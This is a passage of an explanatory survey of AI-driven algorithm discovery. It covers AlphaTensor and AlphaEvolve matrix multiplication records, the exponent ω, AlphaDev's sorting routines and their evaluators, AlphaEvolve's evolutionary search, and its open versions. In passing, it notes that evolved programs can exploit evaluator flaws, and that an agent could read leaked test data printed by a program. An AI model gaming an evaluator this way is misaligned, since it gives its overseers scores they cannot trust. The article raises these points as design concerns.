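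The AlphaTensor team calculated a standard factor that bounds how much rounding errors can grow, where lower is better. It was 144 for Strassen's scheme applied twice and ranged from 136 to 1,046 for AlphaTensor's schemes. The search happened to find a slightly more stable scheme and many much worse ones. Later work made accuracy a goal in itself. For example, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) seeks better accuracy while keeping the 48 products.

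### AlphaEvolve's 48 products

Davis (2025) reports in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that DeepMind conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end because the team couldn't extend it beyond matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent, approaches the problem less directly, by evolving a program that searches for multiplication schemes. The starting program was a standard numerical optimiser, which begins with random coefficients and gradually adjusts them until the sum of the rank-one tensors is close to the target.

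The evaluator runs the evolved program from many random starting points, or seeds. Novikov and colleagues describe the score as the lowest number of products for which the program finds a scheme, together with the share of seeds that reach it. The share shows progress between records. For example, if one program reaches 49 products from 2% of seeds and another from 20%, the second is a better program to evolve further, though neither has reached 48.

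An optimiser of this kind produces coefficients such as 0.4998, which make a scheme almost correct. The evaluator rounds them to the nearest whole or half number before checking the scheme, so an approximate solution passes only if rounding turns it into an exact one.

AlphaEvolve lowered the best known number of multiplications for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. For a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix, the number fell from 66 to 63. For two 4×4 matrices, it fell from 49 to 48 with a scheme that uses complex numbers.

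Davis objected that this makes the count of 48 misleading for matrices of real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real products. To multiply x + yi by u + vi, you compute xu, yv and (x + y)(u + v). The real part is xu − yv, and the imaginary part is the third product minus the other two. If only one of the 48 products is complex, the scheme takes 50 real products, and if all of them are, it takes 144. The objection concerns small matrices, because for large ones complex arithmetic multiplies the number of operations by at most a constant, so the exponent stays the same.

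Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme. You can multiply A by B by first multiplying U⁻¹AV by V⁻¹BW, for any invertible matrices U, V and W of the right size, and then undoing U and W in the result. This turns any scheme into a family of schemes with the same number of products but different coefficients. They show that the same change can put complex numbers into Strassen's scheme, which doesn't need them. They also found matrices that turn AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with only rational coefficients, which still takes 48 products and works wherever division by 2 is possible. The same technique gave a rational version of the 63-product scheme. Davis was right about the scheme AlphaEvolve found, but real matrices can now be multiplied with the rational one instead.

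### Was this the first improvement since 1969?

Fawzi and colleagues described their 47-product scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's scheme for 4×4 matrices in a finite number system since 1969. Novikov and colleagues made a similar claim for their 48-product scheme over the complex numbers. People had multiplied 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with fewer than 49 products decades earlier, although readers could easily conclude otherwise from these claims.

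In 1968 the computer scientist Shmuel Winograd used the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each entry of a 4×4 result is a sum of four products, so computing it takes two uses of the identity. Each use needs one new product, which makes 32 for the 16 entries. The products a₁a₂ depend only on the row and the products b₁b₂ only on the column, so the program computes them once and reuses them. There are 8 of each, which brings the total to 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

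The identity holds only if b₂a₂ = a₂b₂, which is true for ordinary numbers but usually false for matrices, so these methods don't work on blocks and can't be applied recursively. The DeepMind teams' claims are about schemes that do work on blocks, the kind that improve the exponent. But Dumas and colleagues note that someone had announced a similar 48-product result for such a scheme before AlphaEvolve.

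### Later searches and current records

The Decoder reported that one of AlphaTensor's records lasted about a week. For 5×5 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only matched the known count of 98 products, and Dumas and colleagues cite a scheme that uses 93.

Many newer records come from *flip graphs*, which need no neural network. A flip graph search starts from a correct scheme and repeatedly rewrites two of its rank-one tensors. If two of them share their first list A, then

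A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B′⊗C′ = A⊗B⊗(C + C′) + A⊗(B′ − B)⊗C′

where ⊗ means that the lists are multiplied into a table. Both sides are equal, so the scheme stays correct after every step. If B′ happens to equal B, the last term is zero and the scheme has one product fewer. AlphaTensor has a correct scheme only at the end of a successful game, while a flip graph search has one all the time.

*Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) combines this approach with a method for joining smaller schemes. It covers all 680 formats with dimensions up to 16 and improves the records for 207 of them. For 84 formats, it also gives schemes that use only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, where the previously known schemes needed other coefficients.

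Most records for single formats don't help with very large matrices. A scheme with R products for an n×m matrix times an m×p matrix gives an exponent of 3 log R / log(nmp). Strassen's exponent is 2.807. AlphaTensor's 76-product scheme gives a worse exponent, 2.821, and AlphaEvolve's 63-product scheme gives a slightly better one, 2.805. After Perminov's work, 52 known schemes beat Strassen's exponent.

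### How low can the exponent go?

The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, written ω, measures how fast the number of operations must grow with matrix size, even with the best possible method. The table compares the exponents of practical schemes with theoretical results on ω.

| Result | Year | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | – | 3 |
| Strassen's 7 products for 2×2 | 1969 | 2.807 |
| 47 products for 4×4, modulo 2 only | 2022 | 2.778 |
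| 48 products for 4×4 | 2025 | 2.792 |
| Upper bound on ω, using AlphaEvolve | August 2026 | 2.371177 |
| Exact value of ω | November 2026 | 2.25 |

For almost 40 years, the best upper bounds on ω have come from the *laser method*, which proves that fast algorithms exist without producing usable ones. Its latest versions require solving a large optimisation problem. Any solution that satisfies the constraints proves an upper bound on ω, so a program can score a candidate exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 this way.

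People achieved more than half of the reduction in the bound. They rewrote the problem to run on machine-learning hardware, which let them raise the number of adjustable values from about 25,000 to 7 million, and they designed a new optimiser. These changes lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimiser, which brought the total reduction to about 0.000162, so AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of it.

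The record stood for less than two months. OpenAI's AI-generated proofs lowered the bound to 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4 = 2.25 in early October. These proofs start from polynomials instead of the laser method. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, explains the idea with a polynomial A that has to be multiplied by each of P₁, P₂, …, P_{c+1}. Instead of doing this directly, you multiply A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. You then shift each result by one more power of z than the last and add them up. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

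AP₁ − z^c·AP_{c+1}

If c is large enough, the two terms don't overlap, so you can read off AP₁ and work out the other products one after another. This gives c + 1 products from c multiplications. The differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the saving, but part of one more product fits in the gap between the two remaining terms. Repeating this in many variables gives an overall saving.

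OpenAI's proof didn't produce an algorithm, but Pass used its idea to build explicit schemes of Strassen's type, with exponents as close to 9/4 as desired. He calls them "galactic" because their constants are so large that they would help only with impossibly large matrices. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound over every field, including arithmetic modulo 2, whereas AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications depend on the number system.

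On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. Searching for better schemes could never have settled the question. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) summarises the argument. If a faster algorithm existed, you could use it repeatedly to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than a proven minimum. OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild in which two separate checkers accepted the proof.

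We can learn little about small matrices from the exact exponent. According to Maier, OpenAI's proof shows that multiplying n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 products or divisions. For 4×4 matrices that lower bound is 12, so it leaves open whether 47 products are enough in ordinary arithmetic.

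## How did AlphaDev judge that a sorting routine was faster?

AlphaDev uses the same kind of game-playing search as AlphaTensor to find short programs that sort a few numbers. A sorting routine needs one score for whether it sorts every input correctly and another for how fast it runs.

General sorting functions rely heavily on these small routines. Quicksort, a common method, picks one item, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side the same way. This breaks a long list into many short pieces, and a sorting library has special routines for the shortest. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that programs call one C++ library's three-, four- and five-item routines trillions of times a day.

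The obvious way to sort three numbers uses branches, such as "if the first is larger than the second, swap them". A processor starts on the instructions after a branch before the comparison is finished, so it has to predict the outcome. Wrong predictions waste time, and they are common when the numbers are in random order. A *sorting network* avoids this by running the same series of compare-and-swap steps whatever the numbers are. The idea of using one for small sorts predates AlphaDev. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues pointed out in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015) that removing the loops from a library's small sorts gives branch-free code equivalent to a sorting network.

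### One instruction at a time

AlphaDev writes in assembly language, where each line is one processor instruction. It starts from an empty program and adds one instruction per move. It mostly uses three kinds of instruction, which copy a number, compare two numbers, or copy a number only if the last comparison had a certain result. The third kind, a *conditional move*, lets a program swap numbers without a branch.

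After each move, the evaluator runs the unfinished program on a set of test inputs. The neural network that guides the search receives the instructions so far and the numbers they leave in memory. The reward has one part for correct outputs and one for speed.

### The unnecessary copy

In a sorting network, each compare-and-swap takes four instructions: a copy to save a number from being overwritten, a comparison and two conditional moves. Sorting three numbers takes three compare-and-swaps, plus three instructions to load the numbers and three to store them. That makes 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found a routine with 17.

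Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, wrote out the 18 instructions and marked the one that can go. The routine keeps its numbers in four registers, which are storage slots inside the processor. If we call them F, L, M and H, it works like this:

1. Put the first number in F, the smaller of the other two in L and the larger in H.
2. Compare F with H. Put the smaller in M and the larger in H. F still holds the first number.
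3. Copy M into F.
4. Compare M with L. If M is at least as large, copy L into F. Otherwise, copy L into M.
5. Store F, M and H as the sorted list.

| After step | Input 3, 1, 2 | Input 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F = 3, L = 1, H = 2 | F = 1, L = 2, H = 3 |
| 2 | F = 3, L = 1, M = 2, H = 3 | F = 1, L = 2, M = 1, H = 3 |
| 3 | F becomes 2 | F stays 1 |
| 4 | F becomes 1 | M becomes 2 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

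AlphaDev's version leaves out step 3. This makes no difference for 3, 1, 2 because step 4 overwrites F. For 1, 3, 2, F already holds the right number.

The same reasoning covers every input. The copy in step 3 matters only if step 4 leaves F unchanged, which happens when M is smaller than L. M is either the first number or the larger of the other two. The larger of the other two can't be smaller than L, so M must be the first number, which F already holds.

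### When tests amount to a proof

A routine that only copies and compares numbers treats 3, 1, 2 the same way as 30, 10, 20. Its behaviour depends only on the order of the inputs, so a finite list of tests covers every possible input. Three numbers have 13 possible orderings, counting ties: 6 where all three differ, 6 where exactly two are equal, and 1 where all three are equal. Four numbers have 75 and five have 541. AlphaDev's evaluator tests all of them, so its check is exact.

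Sorting routines need to be tested on inputs with ties as well as inputs without them. Suppose you take a correct routine for sorting three numbers and add instructions at the end that overwrite the largest number, then restore it only if the smallest is less than the middle one. The new routine still sorts three different numbers correctly from all 6 starting orders, but it turns 1, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) tests only the orders without ties, so its check would accept this routine.

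The number of cases grows quickly, to 4,683 for six numbers and 47,293 for seven. An ordinary sorting network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every other list, so six numbers would need only 64 tests. But this shortcut can fail for assembly programs. Mankowitz and colleagues give a four-item program that sorts all 16 lists of 0s and 1s but not 4, 3, 2, 1. It has 26 instructions, while the shortest correct routine they found has 28, so it could have been accepted as a record in a search that relied on the shortcut.

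The shortcut is provably safe if conditional moves only involve values within the range of the two numbers just compared. A variant of AlphaDev restricted to such programs saved three instructions when sorting six items, two for seven and one for eight.

Outside sorting, AlphaDev's tests were less conclusive. The evaluator used 80 inputs covering common cases to test a routine that unpacks numbers stored in a Google data format. AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast as the existing one, but passing those tests doesn't prove that it works on every input.

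AlphaDev also improved a hash function, which turns data such as a user name into a short code for looking things up. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that the new version was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes and that Google released it in its open-source Abseil library. A hash function should rarely give two inputs the same code, so its correctness is a matter of degree, and an evaluator has to count these collisions as well as measure speed.

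### Length as a stand-in for time

Counting a program's instructions is much quicker than timing it. To find out whether length could replace time in the reward, the team generated correct programs of various lengths and timed them. The table shows the correlation between length and time, where 1 means that time rises in a straight line with length. It also gives the instruction counts of the best human routines and of those AlphaDev found when rewarded for short programs.

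| Routine sorts | Human | AlphaDev | Correlation of length and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 3 items | 18 | 17 | 1.00 |
| exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 | 1.00 |
| exactly 5 items | 46 | 42 | 0.98 |
| up to 3 items | 33 | 21 | 0.65 |
| up to 4 items | 66 | 37 | −0.02 |
| up to 5 items | 115 | 63 | −0.68 |

Routines that sort a fixed number of items have no branches, so every instruction runs every time. Routines that sort up to a given number of items need branches, so each input uses only some of the instructions. Among routines for up to five items, longer ones tended to be faster.

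The team therefore based AlphaDev's reward for these routines on measured running time. Each measurement covered 10,000 random inputs. The team used the fifth percentile of the measured times, a value near the fast end, because it assumed that interruptions only slow a program down. The evaluator used ten machines during the search and 100 in the final comparison. AlphaDev also learned to predict running times, so the evaluator had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs.

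The resulting routines took 4–6% less time than the human ones. For up to four items, the human routine picks a separate sorting network for each length, while AlphaDev's sorts the first three items and then inserts the fourth if there is one.

On a competitive programming problem, AlphaDev's program took 12% less time than the human one because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. It had 29 instructions and the human program had 13, so a search that rewarded short programs would have rejected it.

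### From 70% to 1.7%

The team translated the fixed-length routines into C++ and put them into the LLVM project's standard sorting library. The headline result was that sorting became up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. "70% faster" here means that it takes 70% less time. These are the reductions for 32-bit whole numbers on three processors, in percent:

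| Items in the list | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 51 | 60 |
| 4 | 64 | 58 | 70 |
| 5 | 71 | 61 | 70 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 262,144 | 1.0 | 1.7 | no clear change |

The gain shrinks because a long sort spends most of its time on other work. If quicksort splits 262,144 items in half each time, it goes through the whole list 13 times before the pieces are down to 32 items. According to Justine, the library then sorts most of these pieces with insertion sort and uses the new routines only for those with five items or fewer. If a routine takes 70% less time and the total falls by 1.7%, the routine accounted for only about 2.4% of the original total.

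The result for long lists also depends on the type of data. Across three processors and three data types, the change in the time to sort 262,144 items ranged from a 2.8% decrease for 64-bit whole numbers on the AMD processor to a 1.2% increase for decimal numbers on the Intel processor.

Most of the gain on short lists seems to come from removing branches, not from AlphaDev's shortcuts. For four items, AlphaDev's routine had 28 instructions, the same number as the human sorting network, and Justine's translation shows that the library's new four-item routine is an ordinary network of five compare-and-swaps. The new routine still took 57–75% less time than the library's old code, which had branches.

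### Shorter and faster routines

After a brute-force search of about 10³² programs that took more than three days, Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that no program for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions. Within weeks of publication, Neri (2023) gave programs with 14 and 15 instructions in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

The 14-instruction program uses a loop to save space. It runs 10 instructions if the largest number is already last and 20 otherwise, so it often does more work despite being shorter. The 15-instruction program has no loop or branches. It uses a table to look up where each number belongs, based on the results of three comparisons. This requires kinds of instructions that AlphaDev didn't have.

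Ullrich and Hack confirmed that 17 instructions is the minimum if a program can use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves. They also proved that AlphaDev's 28 instructions for four items is the minimum under the same restriction, assuming one load and one store per item. They didn't test inputs with ties, but their proof still holds because no shorter program passed even this easier test.

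The claim about speed is weaker. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version for three items, which compiles to 18 instructions. AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine took 7–29% longer than this version, depending on the processor and compiler. The shortest program is therefore not necessarily the fastest, despite the correlation of 1.00 between length and time.

Ullrich and Hack tested this more thoroughly by generating all 5,602 of the shortest three-item routines that passed their check. The slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest, although all had the same number of instructions. The table gives times in milliseconds for the routines alone and as part of two general sorting methods. For each source, Ullrich and Hack picked the best version separately for each test.

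| Three-item routine | Alone | In quicksort | In merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest from the full list | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| Simple handwritten swaps | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |
| Slowest from the full list | 10.9 | 982 | 1,595 |

AlphaDev's routine is faster than Neri's when it runs alone but slower inside both larger sorts. The top row may look slightly better than it should, because picking the fastest of thousands of routines favors those whose measured times were low by chance.

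Their search was also faster. On an ordinary computer, it found a three-item routine in 0.1 seconds and a five-item one in 11 minutes, while AlphaDev took 6 minutes and about 17 hours on Google's specialised chips. The search is this fast because it discards unpromising programs, so it can miss some of the best ones. Proving the minimum for four items without this shortcut took two weeks.

Faster routines also exist outside AlphaDev's set of instructions. Many processors have instructions that return the smaller or larger of two numbers directly. Ullrich and Hack's routines that use these instructions took 21–28% less time than their best ones with conditional moves. On Justine's Intel computer, a simple quicksort ran about 7% faster without the special routines for two to five items. Google's vectorised quicksort, which processes many numbers at once, was more than four times as fast as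 either version.

AlphaDev's advantage over other searches is clearest for routines with branches. Mankowitz and colleagues compared it with a search that makes random changes to a program. When the random search started from a good human routine, it matched AlphaDev at sorting three to five items and used less computing power. For routines that handle varying numbers of items, which have branches, AlphaDev found faster programs even when the random search started from a good human routine. Ullrich and Hack's method doesn't cover these routines, because it generates only programs without branches.

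## How does AlphaEvolve search with an evaluator?

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, lets the user define the problem by supplying an evaluator, so the same search can work on circle packings, matrix multiplication or data-centre scheduling. By contrast, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each played a game that researchers had designed for one kind of result.

### What the user supplies

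The user writes a description of the problem, an initial program and an evaluation function. Two comment lines, EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END, mark a part of the program that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. A program can have several blocks, and everything outside them stays fixed, as FunSearch's skeleton does. The initial program must run, but it can be as simple as a function that returns a constant.

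The evaluation function runs the program and returns one or more named scores, which AlphaEvolve tries to raise. If the user wants to reduce something, such as running time, the function returns its negative. The function is outside the marked blocks, so the language model can propose any packing algorithm but can't change how a candidate is scored, as a Google Cloud tutorial points out. A program can still exploit a flaw in the evaluator.

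For the mathematical problems that Georgiev and colleagues studied, preparing all this usually took no more than a few hours.

### One round of the search

Novikov and colleagues illustrate a round with a program that trains an image classifier. AlphaEvolve picks a program to improve, called the *parent*, and a few other programs as inspiration. The parent's classifier labels 86.2% of images correctly, and an earlier program's classifier labels 79.6% correctly.

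The prompt contains the code and scores of both programs and instructions for proposing changes. Users can add equations, code or research papers. They can also list alternative wordings for AlphaEvolve to choose from at random, which makes the model's suggestions more varied. A language model can write further instructions, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database.

The model replies with edits to the parent. Each edit quotes the lines to replace and gives the new lines. In the example, the model increases the number of building blocks in the neural network from three to six and switches to a different training method. For very short programs, users can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

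AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluation function on the new program and stores the program with its scores and output. Many rounds run at the same time, so one slow evaluation doesn't hold up the rest. The original system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many suggestions quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.

### How the database keeps different programs

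A database that kept only the top scorers would soon fill with variations on one idea. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from a method called *MAP-Elites* and from islands, the separate populations that FunSearch also used. The open systems described below work on the same principles, and their developers explain the details.

MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features other than the score and keeps the best program in each cell. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses features computed by the evaluator, which can include the program's complexity, and divides each into ten equal ranges. Suppose the only feature is length, a 20-line program scores 2.3 and a 200-line program scores 2.6. Both survive because they are in different cells. A new 22-line program that scores 2.4 would fall in the same cell as the 20-line one and replace it,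 even though it scores less than the long program. A short program with a lower score is worth keeping because it may contain an idea that later turns out to be better than the long one's.

Good programs occasionally move between islands. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) copies top performers to neighbouring islands but never an island's single best program, because otherwise all the islands would soon be evolving the same program.

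### Evaluating slow programs

Some evaluations take hours, for example when the program trains a neural network. AlphaEvolve can therefore use an *evaluation cascade*, a series of increasingly demanding tests in which a program advances only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones. If the full test takes ten hours and a one-minute test rules out 90% of candidates, testing 100 candidates takes about 102 hours instead of 1,000.

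The early tests have to resemble the later ones, or the cascade will discard good programs. For example, FunSearch's bin-packing rule for evenly spread item sizes beats best fit only on longer lists, so a first stage that required programs to beat best fit on short lists would have rejected it.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three stages. The first checks the code's syntax and security without running its main logic, and gives a huge penalty to programs that fail. The second tests correctness and gives partial credit based on how many tests the program passes, which lets the search repair a broken program step by step. Only correct programs reach the third stage, which measures performance. As with the lenient score for triangle-free graphs, the penalty for errors must be large enough that no incorrect program can rank first.

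Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate if many machines share the work. Sharing matters because each program builds on earlier ones, so evolution needs many steps in sequence. AlphaEvolve's program for finding matrix multiplication schemes took 15 mutations to develop. If each had needed a 100-hour evaluation on one machine, the evaluations would have taken at least two months. With 100 machines sharing each evaluation equally, they would have taken 15 hours. Many evaluations are easy to divide. For example, each machine can run the same search from a different random starting point.

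### More than one score

A user may care about both accuracy and speed. Suppose program A is 95% accurate and takes 40 milliseconds, B is 93% accurate and takes 20, and C is 92% accurate and takes 30. B beats C on both measures, but neither A nor B beats the other on both. The programs that no other program beats in this way form the *Pareto frontier*, here A and B. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, users can set how often the search picks parents from this frontier. The reference recommends three to five scores because the comparison works less well with more, since nearly every program is then best at something.

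Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often help even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that do well by different standards tend to work differently, so including them in prompts leads the model to more varied ideas.

Some qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are hard to define in code. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade them, then either add the grade to the other scores or discard programs that fall short. The grade is a proxy, so a mathematical construction still needs a separate exact check.

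### Compared with FunSearch

The table follows a comparison by Novikov and colleagues.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function | A whole file of code |
| Size of the evolved code | Up to 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Programs sampled | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors or specialised chips |
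| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The best available, which improve results |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, background and feedback |
| Scores | One | One or more |

A search that samples fewer programs can still use more computing. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes an experiment with two million programs that would take 160 evaluators two days, or 7,680 hours in total and about 14 seconds per program. A thousand candidates at 100 hours each would take 100,000 hours. AlphaEvolve allows more computing per candidate, so it can evolve programs that run long computations themselves, such as searching for an object or training a model.

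### Evolving a construction or a search for one

AlphaEvolve can evolve different kinds of program for the same mathematical problem. The simplest kind builds the object directly, as FunSearch's programs did. Novikov and colleagues suspect that this works best for highly symmetric objects, which short programs can describe.

In *search mode*, each program is a heuristic that looks for a good object within a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds. The evaluator scores the best object the heuristic finds. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode whenever they wanted a good construction and didn't need to understand how the program found it. A call to a language model is slow, but one call can produce a heuristic that tests millions of objects with little computation. Each heuristic can also start from the best object found so far.

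To see what this means in practice, take two circles in a square with sides of length 1, and try to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A candidate packing consists of two centres and two radii, r₁ and r₂. The evaluator checks that both circles lie inside the square and that their centres are at least r₁ + r₂ apart. It then returns r₁ + r₂. Suppose the best packing so far has two circles of radius 0.25 side by side, for a score of 0.5. Three heuristics might do as follows:

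| Heuristic | Starting packing | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Moves one centre slightly left, right, up or down, enlarges the circles as far as they fit, and keeps only improvements | 0.5 |
| B | None | Tries a million random pairs of centres | about 0.58 |
| C | B's packing | Moves both centres at random by smaller and smaller amounts | 0.5857 |

Heuristic A gets stuck because moving a centre left or right lowers the sum, and moving it up or down doesn't raise it. Heuristic B finds packings with the circles near opposite corners, and heuristic C refines one of those packings.

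C gets the highest score, although B made most of the progress. A heuristic that returned its starting packing unchanged would tie with the current record. The score therefore measures the quality of the packing, which depends partly on what earlier heuristics found. Georgiev and colleagues say the final result often comes from a chain of specialised heuristics, with broad searches early on and fine adjustments later. The last program in the chain may be of little use on its own.

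A short proof shows how close C came to the best possible packing of two circles. Let s = r₁ + r₂. Each centre is at least its circle's radius away from every side, so the centres are at most 1 − s apart both horizontally and vertically. The distance between them is therefore at most √2(1 − s). It must also be at least s, so s ≤ 2 − √2 ≈ 0.5858.

With 26 circles, the best arrangement is much harder to find. Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025), which announces an open version of AlphaEvolve, describes a run on this problem. The first program placed the circles in rings and scored 1.87. After 10 generations a tighter arrangement of rings scored 2.18, and after 100 a grid scored 2.32. The final program used a standard numerical optimiser to find good positions instead of specifying them directly, which raised the score to 2.634.

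OpenEvolve's developer changed the settings partway through, including by suggesting optimisation techniques in the prompt. The announcement nevertheless credits OpenEvolve with discovering the power of mathematical optimisation. Its result roughly matched the earlier record of 2.6340, just short of the 2.6358 that Novikov and colleagues had reached with AlphaEvolve.

### Programs that must work at every size

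In what Georgiev and colleagues call *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that takes a size n and builds an object of that size. The evaluator scores the program over a range of sizes. The researchers hope that good solutions for small n will reveal a pattern that works for all n.

The range matters because a rule may work only at small sizes, like the multiple-of-3 rule for triangle-free graphs, which first fails at nine vertices. An evaluator that tested every size up to 20 would catch that failure, but a program that passed all 20 tests could still fail at 21. In this mode, the program is the result, so it needs a proof or a held-out test on other sizes. Georgiev and colleagues found this mode harder to use than search mode, but it produced some of the results they found most exciting.

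### Open versions

Google DeepMind didn't release AlphaEvolve's code, but others built open systems from the published description. One of these, OpenEvolve, appeared in May 2025, within a week of the paper. It has the same main parts as AlphaEvolve, and *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs* (2026) describes it as the open framework closest to the original.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, tried to reduce the number of programs the search has to evaluate. Their system, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, differs from AlphaEvolve in three main ways:

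- **It spreads attention among parents.** A program's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of programs already derived from it. If two programs score equally and one has four descendants while the other has none, the first is only a fifth as likely to be picked.
- **It rejects near-copies before running them.** The system measures how similar a new program is to those already on its island. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95 out of 1, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful.
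- **It learns which language models to use.** A model gets more calls if its edits improve on the parent program, and large improvements count for disproportionately more than small ones. A model that usually fails but sometimes makes a big advance can therefore keep its place.

Lange and colleagues report beating AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles with only 150 programs.

CodeEvolve, developed by a team led by researchers at the Brazilian company Inter&Co, evolves prompts as well as programs. It scores each prompt by the best program that prompt has produced, so failed programs don't lower the score. When progress stalls, CodeEvolve spends more of its rounds on new approaches and fewer on refining the best programs. Assumpção and colleagues compared it with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, giving each system the same model and budget, and CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems.

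All these systems normally produce each candidate with a single request to a language model, which can't run the code before submitting it. AgenticEvolve instead gives each island a language model agent that works on it throughout the search. Between official evaluations, the agent can write its own test cases, run the program on them and fix problems. Peng and colleagues hide the official test cases and return only scores and brief error reports, because a program could otherwise print the test data for the agent to read. On bin packing and job scheduling, AgenticEvolve needed far fewer official evaluations than OpenEvolve to reach the same quality.

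### Google's cloud service

When Google announced AlphaEvolve, it planned early access for academic partners and was only exploring a wider release, according to VentureBeat. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers in December 2025. AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026).

Google runs the language models, the program database and the software that builds the prompts. Customers write the evaluator and run it on machines of their choice. Their software requests a candidate, runs it and sends back the scores, with optional comments for the next prompt. In the circle-packing tutorial, the evaluator returns a score of minus infinity for a packing with overlapping circles, along with an explanation of what went wrong. Because customers choose the machines, an evaluator can use equipment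 that Google doesn't control. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, ran candidates on its Frontier supercomputer.

As of late 2026, the service allows up to 100,000 programs and seven days per experiment, with up to 30 programs in progress at once. Its default model has been Gemini 4 Argon since 26 October. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* suggests starting with about 100 programs and using thousands for hard problems. If the scores show no clear trend after about 1,550 programs, it advises pausing to revise the problem description or the penalties. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote customers including the retailer Coolblue, which used 200 iterations to improve its demand forecasts, and the payments company Klarna, which tested nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks to speed up a model's training.

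Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* also lists unsuitable uses. The service doesn't turn a plain description or broken code into a working program, and it is the wrong tool for problems that existing algorithms solve exactly, such as linear programming. Google also advises against starting from a program that is already close to optimal, because the search would have little room to improve it. The API reference recommends continuous scores rather than pass-or-fail ones.

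## What has AlphaEvolve added to mathematics?

AlphaEvolve has matched the best known constructions for most of the mathematical problems people have given it, and improved on them for a minority. Novikov and colleagues first tried it on over 50 problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the matched constructions may be the best possible.

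Most of the gains were small. One of the larger ones was a way to pack 12 hexagons of side length 1 into a hexagon of side length 3.942, down from 4. One of the smallest lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

Davis objected in June 2025 that the team had described only the 13 problems with improvements, so nobody could see where AlphaEvolve had failed or how much work each attempt took. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, later reported on 67 problems and listed the failures too.

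### Records and failures

The table gives a few results from the 67 problems. Higher is better except for the cubes.

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Volume of a solid that can pass round two corners of a 3D corridor | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |
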